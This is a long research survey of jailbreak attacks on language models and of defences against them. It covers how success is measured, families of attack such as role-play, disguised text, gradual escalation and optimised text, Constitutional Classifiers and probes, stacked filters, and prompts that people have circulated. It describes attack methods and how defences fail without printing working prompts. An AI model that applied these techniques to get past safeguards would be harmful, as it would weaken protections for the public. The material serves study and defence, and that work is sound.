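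Real tries are rarely independent in this sense, partly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose that half the requests have a 4% chance of success on each try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 2%, but after 100 tries only about 49% of the requests will have succeeded. If 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate will still be 2% after 100 tries. Many attacks also revise the prompt after each failure, so a later try may have a better chance than the first, or may repeat the same mistake. On a public service, the developer may close the account before the attacker has made 100 tries.

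Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect directly by sending 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. With one try per request, none of the three judges counted any answer as a success. With 100 tries per request, the success rate was 100% according to the search for refusal phrases, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the StrongREJECT-style judge. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated about 42%. So one refusal was poor evidence that the model would keep refusing, even though some of the apparent successes were incoherent text.

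A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries, so a judge that is accurate enough for a test with one try may be useless for a test with 100. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one success for 63% of the requests on which all 100 tries failed.

The number of tries allowed can change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first found that an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for the nested-fiction attack. When they limited each attack to five answers per request, the rewording attack's success rate fell to 16% and the nested-fiction attack's rose to 66%. The new limit also left the rewording attack with a single starting point, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

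In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on comparing success rates that measure different things or measure them badly. A success rate is most informative when compared with others obtained using the same requests, judge and number of tries, including the rate for the plain requests with no jailbreak.

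### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak may overcome a refusal and still get a worse answer than the model could have given. Souly and colleagues tested this in 2024. They put jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model further trained to remove its safety training, so that a bad answer could not be a form of refusal. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

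Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and found a way to measure it without having to mark instructions for a bomb. They made models refuse questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the results. If $B$ is the accuracy of the original model and $U$ is the accuracy of the answers that the jailbreak obtains, the tax is

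$$\frac{B-U}{B}$$

A drop from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. $U$ excludes refused questions, so the tax is separate from the attack's success rate.

Refusals added for an experiment may behave differently from a developer's own, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. They triggered it by rewriting arithmetic problems to appear to be about dangerous things, such as counting bombs. To check that the odd wording was not itself the problem, they kept only questions that the model could answer when the bombs were replaced with something harmless, such as unicorns.

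Some attacks with similar success rates reduced the accuracy of the model's answers by very different amounts. Jailbroken answers to mathematics questions lost up to 92% of the original accuracy, while attacks that used long runs of examples reduced accuracy only slightly. An attack with a nearly perfect success rate may therefore be almost useless to someone who needs correct answers.

Jailbreaks seem to reduce a model's performance less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, but Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Weaker models often failed to decode a disguised request. Performance fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed recall.

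The questions were multiple-choice, so they are easier to mark than a long practical task and may be easier to answer under a jailbreak. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking and reported the best, so the figures reflect the results a fairly skilled user might get. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

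### Families of attack

Researchers classify jailbreaks in different ways, and many attacks combine several ideas. The families below are grouped by the weakness they exploit.

Role-play prompts exploit the model's training to follow instructions, including instructions to stay in character. Many prompts shared on forums were of this kind, and newer safety training seems to cover them better. A related approach presents a real request as fiction or a hypothetical case, so that the model treats it as imaginary.

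Disguised or translated text exploits mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues proposed as a reason jailbreaks work. A less capable model may misunderstand a request written this way, and a careless judge can mistake its response for compliance.

Long runs of examples exploit a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. If the prompt contains enough examples of compliance, the model becomes more likely to comply, much as in Wolf and colleagues' mixture theorem.

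In gradual escalation, a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes more harmful over several turns. Each step may look like a small extension of what the model has already agreed to. *SoK* attributes the weakness partly to safety training that consists mostly of short, single exchanges.

Machine-optimised jailbreak text comes from an automated search for wording that makes the model more likely to comply. The text may be meaningless to a person. The search works because a model's answer depends on the exact form of its input. It often uses the model's internal values or token probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal.

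Another AI model can also act as the attacker, writing a prompt, examining the reply and trying again. This automates a person's trial and error, so it may find any of the weaknesses above. Of 37 methods that Souly and colleagues compared in 2024, the two most effective used a language model this way, one of them with persuasion techniques designed for people. *SoK* proposes using AI agents to attack models continually during development, so that developers can retrain the models on the failures.

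### Three comparisons of attacks

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions from 16 categories of forbidden use. An earlier version, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gives detailed results for eight models. These include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the figures are now out of date.

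In the earlier version, the baseline success rate, with no jailbreak, averaged 41%. In six of the 16 categories, including political activities and impersonation, the models answered more than three-quarters of the plain questions. Company policies prohibited these uses, but the models had evidently not learned to refuse them.

Jailbreaks raised the average success rate from 8% to 34% on terrorist content and from 6% to 38% on hate and harassment. They lowered it from 86% to 67% on political activities, presumably because they interfered with questions that the models would have answered anyway. For Llama 3, the overall average fell from 39% to 29%, which on its own would suggest that jailbreaks made the model safer.

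The best attack, which used machine-optimised text, had an average success rate of 85%. A role prompt from a public website succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 0% on Llama 3. Most kinds of disguised text averaged only 12% to 28%. Translation into one less common language did better on two models, reaching 79% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but it reached no more than 21% on any other model. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models' ability to understand the language, which fits the theory of mismatched generalisation.

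GPT-4 judged the answers, and Chu and colleagues reported that its labels matched human labels on 94.84% of a sample of 640. When Mu ran the same scoring method with a different language model and other answers, its scores matched human judgments noticeably less closely than StrongREJECT's did. The tests also allowed one method 50 answers per question, any of which could count as a success, but allowed a ready-made prompt only one.

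The Security Cube study in *SoK*, which is broader and newer, tested 13 attacks and five defences on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. It used 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard test set. Two automated judges scored the answers, and people settled disagreements. Without added defences, the average success rate across all attacks was 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (The paper's text gives about 17% for both, but its table of results has the higher figure for Claude.) The average was close to 62% for Mistral-7B, from 2023, and for the much larger DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, so being recent or large did not guarantee resistance.

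Success rates differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. One machine-optimised method succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models, but only 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0% on the other three. The attack with the highest average success rate, 66.6%, embeds the harmful request in an apparently harmless task. It succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which resisted most other attacks, but 0% on Qwen2.5-Max. Gradual escalation was more consistent. It averaged 61.4% and succeeded 53% of the time even on o1-mini.

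*SoK* measures how evenly an attack's success is spread with a concentration index. If $\alpha_i$ is the attack's success rate on model $i$, the index is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j\alpha_j}\right)^2$$

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if an attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The machine-optimised method scored 0.16, about the value for an attack that works equally well on six models and never on the other four. Gradual escalation scored 0.11. A developer checking a new model would probably learn more from gradual escalation, since its success depends less on which model is attacked.

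The attack with the highest average success was also the least stable when researchers generated ten prompts for the same question. On Llama 3, a simple template used about 900 tokens per goal, while the machine-optimised method used about 444,000. *SoK* found no attack that was effective and stable, used few tokens, and transferred easily between models.

HarmBench came out in early 2024, so newer models might have done well because their developers had trained them on its questions. To test this, the researchers trained two older models on HarmBench. The average success rate of jailbreaks against these models fell from about 60% to 32.1%, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet together. It also fell by 26.1 percentage points on a new set of questions that overlapped little with HarmBench. Training on the test could therefore explain much of the newer models' improvement,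 though it did not produce the full improvement in these two models.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) ran a smaller comparison of five families of prompts on seven open-weight models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 50 prompts for each family and sent each prompt once. A language model labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Disguised text drew harmful or partly harmful answers most often, at 62.3%. Hypothetical framing followed at 53.4% and was the most successful family on three of the seven models. Role prompts reached 14.0%, attempts to override the model's instructions 8.0% and plain requests 7.7%.

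However, only 7.1% of the answers to disguised requests were labelled plainly harmful, so the result is closer than it first appears to that of JailbreakRadar, where disguised text performed poorly. Disguised text still ranks first if only plainly harmful answers count, with about 25 of the 45 in the whole study, but that is very few answers on which to base a ranking.

The labels are uncertain. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, and it received only the first 500 characters of each answer. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated it against human judgments, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. They had also seen the judge's results before they decided to count partly harmful answers.

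A second judge, which searched for refusal phrases, ranked the models differently. It gave Llama-3.1-8B the highest jailbreak success rate, 40.8%, whereas the first judge gave that model 18.4% and put Mistral-7B at the top with 62.0%. This was partly because the list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so the search missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals of this kind.

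The study found no statistically significant relation between a model's size and its resistance. The correlation between size and success rate was $-0.64$, which suggests that larger models are safer, but with only seven models a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance ($p=0.12$). Size was an unreliable guide among these models, and the study leaves open whether it matters more generally.

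The three comparisons disagree about disguised text mostly because they used different models, disguises and judges. They better support the narrower conclusion that a model's resistance to one family of attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. In the Security Cube tests, for example, DeepSeek-v3 resisted translation 79% of the time but the machine-optimised method only 1% of the time.

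### Real attackers, complete systems and real harm

The average score across published attacks can understate what a persistent attacker could do. Souly and colleagues calculated the score an attacker would get by trying all 37 methods in their study and keeping the best answer to each question. The average was at least 0.95 out of 1 on each of three models, including GPT-4o, although most of the methods did poorly on their own. Real attackers can also invent methods that no test includes.

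The same calculation can overstate the danger, because it assumes that someone can recognise the best answer. In a laboratory, the judge does this, but a novice who receives 37 conflicting answers about an unfamiliar subject may not be able to tell which is best. On a public service, each attempt also costs money and risks drawing attention.

Most of these rates also describe a model on its own, without the classifiers and account monitoring of a finished product. Audits and tests of defences take these safeguards into account.

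The harm from a jailbreak is even harder to test. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the models' answers would not spread dangerous knowledge. A perfect score would show that the safeguards had failed, but the answers would save an attacker only about an hour's research per question.

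## Laboratory tests of defences

Developers can defend a model by changing the text it learns from or the way it is trained, or by checking prompts, answers and internal activity while it runs. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so tests must also measure how often a defence blocks harmless requests and how much computation it adds.

### Changing the model itself

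A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents on subjects such as making nerve agents from the pre-training data, so that a jailbreak has less to extract. Some of the protection survives in an open-weight model, because an attacker who trains away the refusals still has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. But some of the removed documents would have helped doctors and chemists, and a developer who later wants them back has to repeat an expensive stage of training. A capable model may also infer the missing facts from others, or read them in a document that the user supplies. Filtering suits narrow specialist subjects better than hacking, where most of the harmful skill is ordinary programming.

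Refusal training usually gives a model examples and leaves it to infer the rule behind them. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced an alternative called deliberative alignment, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The company trains the model on examples whose reasoning cites the relevant part of a written safety policy and applies it to the request. It then uses reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring answers against the policy. The trained model recalls the policy without having it in the prompt. A general rule can cover requests disguised in ways that no training example contained, which should reduce the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. However, the model has to write more text before each answer, and a prompt that misleads its reasoning can still lead it to the wrong decision.

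Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful text. The developer takes a copy of the model and trains it on harmful text $x_h$ and ordinary text $x_r$. If $h_0$ stands for the original model's activations and $h$ for the copy's, training minimises

$$c_h\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_h),h(x_h))\big)+c_r\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\|$$

The cosine measures how closely two sets of activations point the same way, so the left-hand term turns the copy's activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original direction. The right-hand term keeps its activations on ordinary text unchanged, and the constants $c_h$ and $c_r$ set the balance between the two terms. If a jailbroken copy starts a harmful answer, the text tends to break down into gibberish. The method can therefore act in the middle of an answer, where Qi and colleagues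 found ordinary refusal training weak, and it adds no computation after training. It depends on the harmful examples resembling what attackers later ask for, and it can garble harmless answers that produce similar activations.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one language model to screen the prompts sent to Anthropic's model and another to screen its answers. They did not change Anthropic's model itself.

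The researchers began with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreaks to them. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers would learn what to let through. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and repeat the process.

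Users see an answer as the model writes it, so at each token the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the system can't take back words that the user has already read, the researchers gradually switched during training from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

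For the main trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 took an active part. The participants spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They sought one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers told them how the system worked and which of their answers had passed. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

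None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant answered only six questions across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because faulty software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the better scores came from long, rambling answers that matched the marking scheme but were not very useful.

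The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then built a version that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted content. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, which used techniques absent from its training. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

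The thousands of hours of red-teaming and the small rise in refusals therefore come from different systems. The 86% also needs careful reading, because Sharma and colleagues kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training and counted an answer as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer. On a sample of prompts that people wrote for the red-teaming trial, the attack success rate was about 14% for the safety-trained model, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

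Anthropic put a model with safeguards online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to try to make it answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four participants passed every level, and the company judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from two weaknesses in the 2025 design. The prompt classifier could miss a harmful request whose parts were scattered through harmless material. The answer classifier read answers without the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer written in a code that only the prompt explained. Both kinds of attack carried a jailbreak tax. On graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it only to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find methods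 that reduced accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it to check every exchange and pass on about a tenth. The smaller classifier can be over-sensitive because a false alarm sends the exchange to the larger one instead of blocking it.

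In the final design, a linear probe takes over the screening. A probe is a simple detector that reads activations which the guarded model has already computed. At token $t$ it multiplies the activations $\psi_t$ by learned weights $W$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result to a probability with the function $\sigma$:

$$p_t=\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b)$$

A single odd token can set off such a probe, so the researchers average its score over 16 tokens during training. Each training label also applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score those as harmful too. The researchers therefore give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so it can still score a harmless opening as harmless. They calculate that a probe for a model with 27 billion parameters needs about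 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a full classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{final}=0.55\,z_{probe}+0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

Red teamers tried to jailbreak each design in turn, using eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

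| Design | Computation relative to 2025 design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the fall in computation. Refusals fell less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but Anthropic's later implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%.

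Robustness probably improved as well, but the counts are small. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a technique that got the final design to answer all eight questions. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The trials also used different bounty rules. Four of the 13 jailbreaks in the top row got answers to every question, which no one had managed against the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, so lowering the refusal rate may have reduced robustness somewhat.

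Some attackers are more skilled than bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence.

Google DeepMind has also developed probes, which it tested on cyberattack requests. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, these probes read only the prompt and use one middle layer of the model, while Anthropic's read the whole exchange and use every layer. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method DeepMind tried. Cybersecurity is the harder subject for a detector because many requests are dual-use.

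Anthropic is also trying to read more from activations than a single probability of harm. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company is increasingly interested in such methods because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Some of the resulting tools translate internal activity into words, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But the interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors are meant largely to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, so the team's warning is weaker evidence about the reliability of a probe that has one narrow task and that people have spent months attacking, though that probe too works alongside a separate classifier.

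### Filters around other companies' models

Anthropic tested its own classifiers on its own models. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six filters from several developers. They ran ten published attacks on seven models and used the filters to check both prompts and answers. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt and the answer both got past the filter and a judge found the answer harmful.

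Xin and colleagues also report a pass rate for each filter, the share of attack prompts that set off no alarm at either stage, whether or not the attack worked. One attack, in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt, succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B without a filter. OpenAI's moderation service let through 28% of these attempts, LlamaGuard 8%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, 1%. Nearly every attack in the study could be detected by at least one filter, so they conclude that earlier work may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

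That conclusion also depends on the filters' false-positive rates. The filter PromptGuard detected almost every jailbreak prompt, but it also flagged all 417 harmless requests, so its flags don't distinguish jailbreaks from harmless requests. The results for o3 and LlamaGuard are better evidence for filters. o3 caught 99% of plain harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless ones, while LlamaGuard caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6%. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged only 5% but missed 23% of the harmful requests.

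These harmless requests were unusually difficult. Xin and colleagues had paired each with a harmful request on the same subject, such as a tutorial on the history of bomb technology with one on making a bomb. A filter would make fewer mistakes on everyday traffic. Speed also separated the filters: LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds per sample, while o3 took about 7 seconds and cost roughly a cent. (The paper's table gives these times in seconds and its text in milliseconds, but a reasoning model could hardly finish in 7 milliseconds.)

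Most of the ten attacks were designed to overcome a model's refusals, not to evade filters. Those that hid the subject of the request did better against some filters. One attack, which disguises the request as a programming task, got 64% of its prompts past OpenAI's moderation service when aimed at Mistral-7B, but almost none past o3.

### Layers that miss the same requests

Because filters miss different attacks, a combination of them might stop nearly every attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested this with 19 attacks and 15 defences that a company can add without retraining its model. Some of the defences block prompts, some reword them, and some block answers. Luo and Han chose five attacks that often succeeded on undefended models, discarded combinations of defences that made a model much less useful, and tested the remaining combinations mainly on two older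 models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

The strongest combination had two prompt filters, one rewording step and three answer filters. It cut attack success by 97.4% on average, so an attack that had worked 90% of the time would work about 2% of the time. It also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks by 9.2%, added about 2.2 seconds to each answer, and needed guard models with a total of 43 billion parameters. A lighter version, with no rewording step and one fewer answer filter, cut attack success by 94.6%, lowered task scores by 7.8% and added about half a second. Rewording was the weakest kind of defence, and even its best version cut attack success by only 30.5% while lowering task scores by 13.9%.

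The strongest combination also did well on two newer small models and a mostly new set of harmful requests, with cuts of 100% for GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But it blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to sound risky. Without it, the two models had refused none of these prompts.

Multiplying the miss rates of stacked filters gives their combined miss rate only if a request that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the rest. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, multiplication gives $0.1^3$, or one request in a thousand. But suppose that 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that none of the filters can detect, and that each filter independently misses about 5.3% of the others. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but slightly more than 5% of harmful requests get past all three, which is 50 times the rate given by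 multiplication.

In general, if $m_i(x)$ is the probability that filter $i$ misses request $x$, and the filters make their remaining mistakes independently, the stack misses

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[m_1(x)\,m_2(x)\,m_3(x)\big]$$

This is the average of the products over all requests. Multiplying the three overall miss rates gives the product of the averages, which is too low whenever the same requests are hard for every filter. An attacker can raise the miss rate further by choosing $x$, and one who discovers the unreadable disguise in the example gets past all three filters every time.

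Luo and Han's results show the same pattern. Used alone, the answer filters LlamaGuard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner left 33.0%, 29.2% and 32.8% of the original attack success. Multiplying these figures gives an expected 3.2% for all three together, but the three together left 13.3%, about four times as much. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks and many tries, not miss rates for single requests.

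Some pairs of filters overlapped less than others in the attacks they missed. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which both judge whether an exchange is harmful, together missed nearly twice as many attacks as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. A newer version of PromptGuard, which looks for signs of a jailbreak, missed only about 1.3 times the predicted number when paired with a larger general-purpose prompt filter. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did. A developer adding a layer may therefore gain more from a detector that works differently than from another good one of the same kind.

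### Rare harm and the safety margin

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged requests would be harmful.

Reducing false positives helps much more here than catching the one harmful request the classifier misses. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, it would raise about 500 false alarms alongside the same 99 true ones, so about one in six flagged requests would be harmful. Raising its detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alarm.

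Staff can't read 10,000 flagged conversations for every million, but another classifier can, so Anthropic's design has two stages. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to sort traffic. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's output includes whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the assessment needs only a few more tokens.

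Self-assessment takes place after the model has answered, so it is a form of monitoring. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, which can itself be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

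A developer may still choose to block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Let $c$ be the cost of blocking a harmless request and $L$ the loss from answering a harmful one. Blocking has the lower expected cost if the probability $p$ that a request is harmful satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{c+L}$$

If letting a harmful exchange through does a million times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any exchange with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers follows the same reasoning. Nobody can measure the damage from a biological weapon well, so the developer has to judge how wide to make the margin.

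Anthropic set such a wide safety margin for Fable 5 that its safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a weapon, and that the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months. Anthropic also made false positives less disruptive by passing blocked requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so that users still got an answer.

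On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests that its classifier sent to a weaker model. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, learn biology and do some clinical work.

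Anthropic attributes the change mainly to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. This would avoid some of the trade-off of raising the blocking threshold, which would also have let more harmful requests through. The evidence for this is less exact than the 85% figure, as the company says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use material.

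The remaining false positives are harder to remove. Fable 5 still passes on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is unsuitable for professional drug development. Legitimate and harmful requests in these fields can be identical, as with the penetration tester and the criminal. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore plans to give vetted biologists separate access.

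### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to all these results is that attackers adapt. Researchers often test a new defence with old attacks, so they learn little about how well it will work against someone who studies it and looks for a way around it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks overcame 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

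The objection applies strongly to the studies by Xin and colleagues and by Luo and Han, who acknowledge that choosing attacks on undefended models may have left out those aimed at particular defences. Their percentages are best read as showing how defences perform against someone who copies a published jailbreak. The trials of Constitutional Classifiers are much better evidence about adaptive attacks, because participants could try again after each failure and, in the 2025 trial, also knew how the system worked.

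No classifier will stop every adaptive attack, and the theorems on filters give no reason to expect otherwise. Defenders of imperfect safeguards argue that the effort an attack takes is a fairer measure than whether any attack succeeds. By this measure, Cunningham and colleagues report some encouraging results. Red teamers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours finding each of the four jailbreaks that got every question answered under the 2025 design. The only such jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. Against the final design, red teamers needed 30 hours to find the one high-risk jailbreak, which did not get every question answered.

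The effort an attacker needs also rises with the number of steps in the task. Sharma and colleagues imagined a weapon that takes many separate steps and an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was their best red teamer's success rate. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step task would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on the next, so the calculation fits an attacker with a collection of narrow jailbreaks much better than one with a universal jailbreak.

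The hours needed to find a jailbreak can also make it seem harder to use than it is. One person may spend 100 hours on the search and then publish the result, after which anyone can copy it in minutes. Defenders need to shorten the time that a published jailbreak keeps working.

In rapid patching, a developer who sees a new jailbreak can use a language model to generate many variations on it, then retrain a classifier to detect the whole group. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak. A patch takes far less time than training a new model, but it may add false positives, and a classifier trained on one type of jailbreak may not detect an unrelated one.

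Developers can patch only the jailbreaks they know about, so they pay outsiders to report them and also run their own searches. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. The company marked the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. If a company can automate the search, well-funded attackers probably can too, and hours of human effort will become a less useful measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find.

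## Prompts in circulation and the people who write them

Outside laboratories, people mostly spread jailbreaks by posting prompts for others to copy and change. The most detailed evidence about these prompts comes from 2023, ChatGPT's first full year.

### A year of posted prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of these, 509 came from three prompt-sharing websites, 469 from six Discord servers, 425 from three Reddit forums and two from an existing dataset. The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels that users had given their own posts. Three people then sorted a sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and they almost always agreed with one another.

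Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared just one. Only 28 accounts kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

The study's 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of similar texts, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find closely linked groups. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts posted versions over 42 days in these small clusters, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days in the larger ones. The day counts measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, which may be much longer than any one version worked.

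Public posts also leave out people with a reason to hide. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord messages asking members not to share prompts more widely, so that developers would not notice the prompts. Anyone planning a crime would have the same reason for secrecy, so public collections probably over-represent hobbyists.

### Whether the prompts worked

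Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that GPT-4 had written about 13 kinds of use that OpenAI restricted. They asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples per model. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question, and failed if it refused or only described the subject. The average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5%, and the best prompts came close to 100%.

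GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions even without a jailbreak. As in the JailbreakRadar tests, this was partly due to questions about political lobbying, 96.7% of which the model answered when asked plainly. Jailbreaks made much more difference to questions about illegal activity, raising the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

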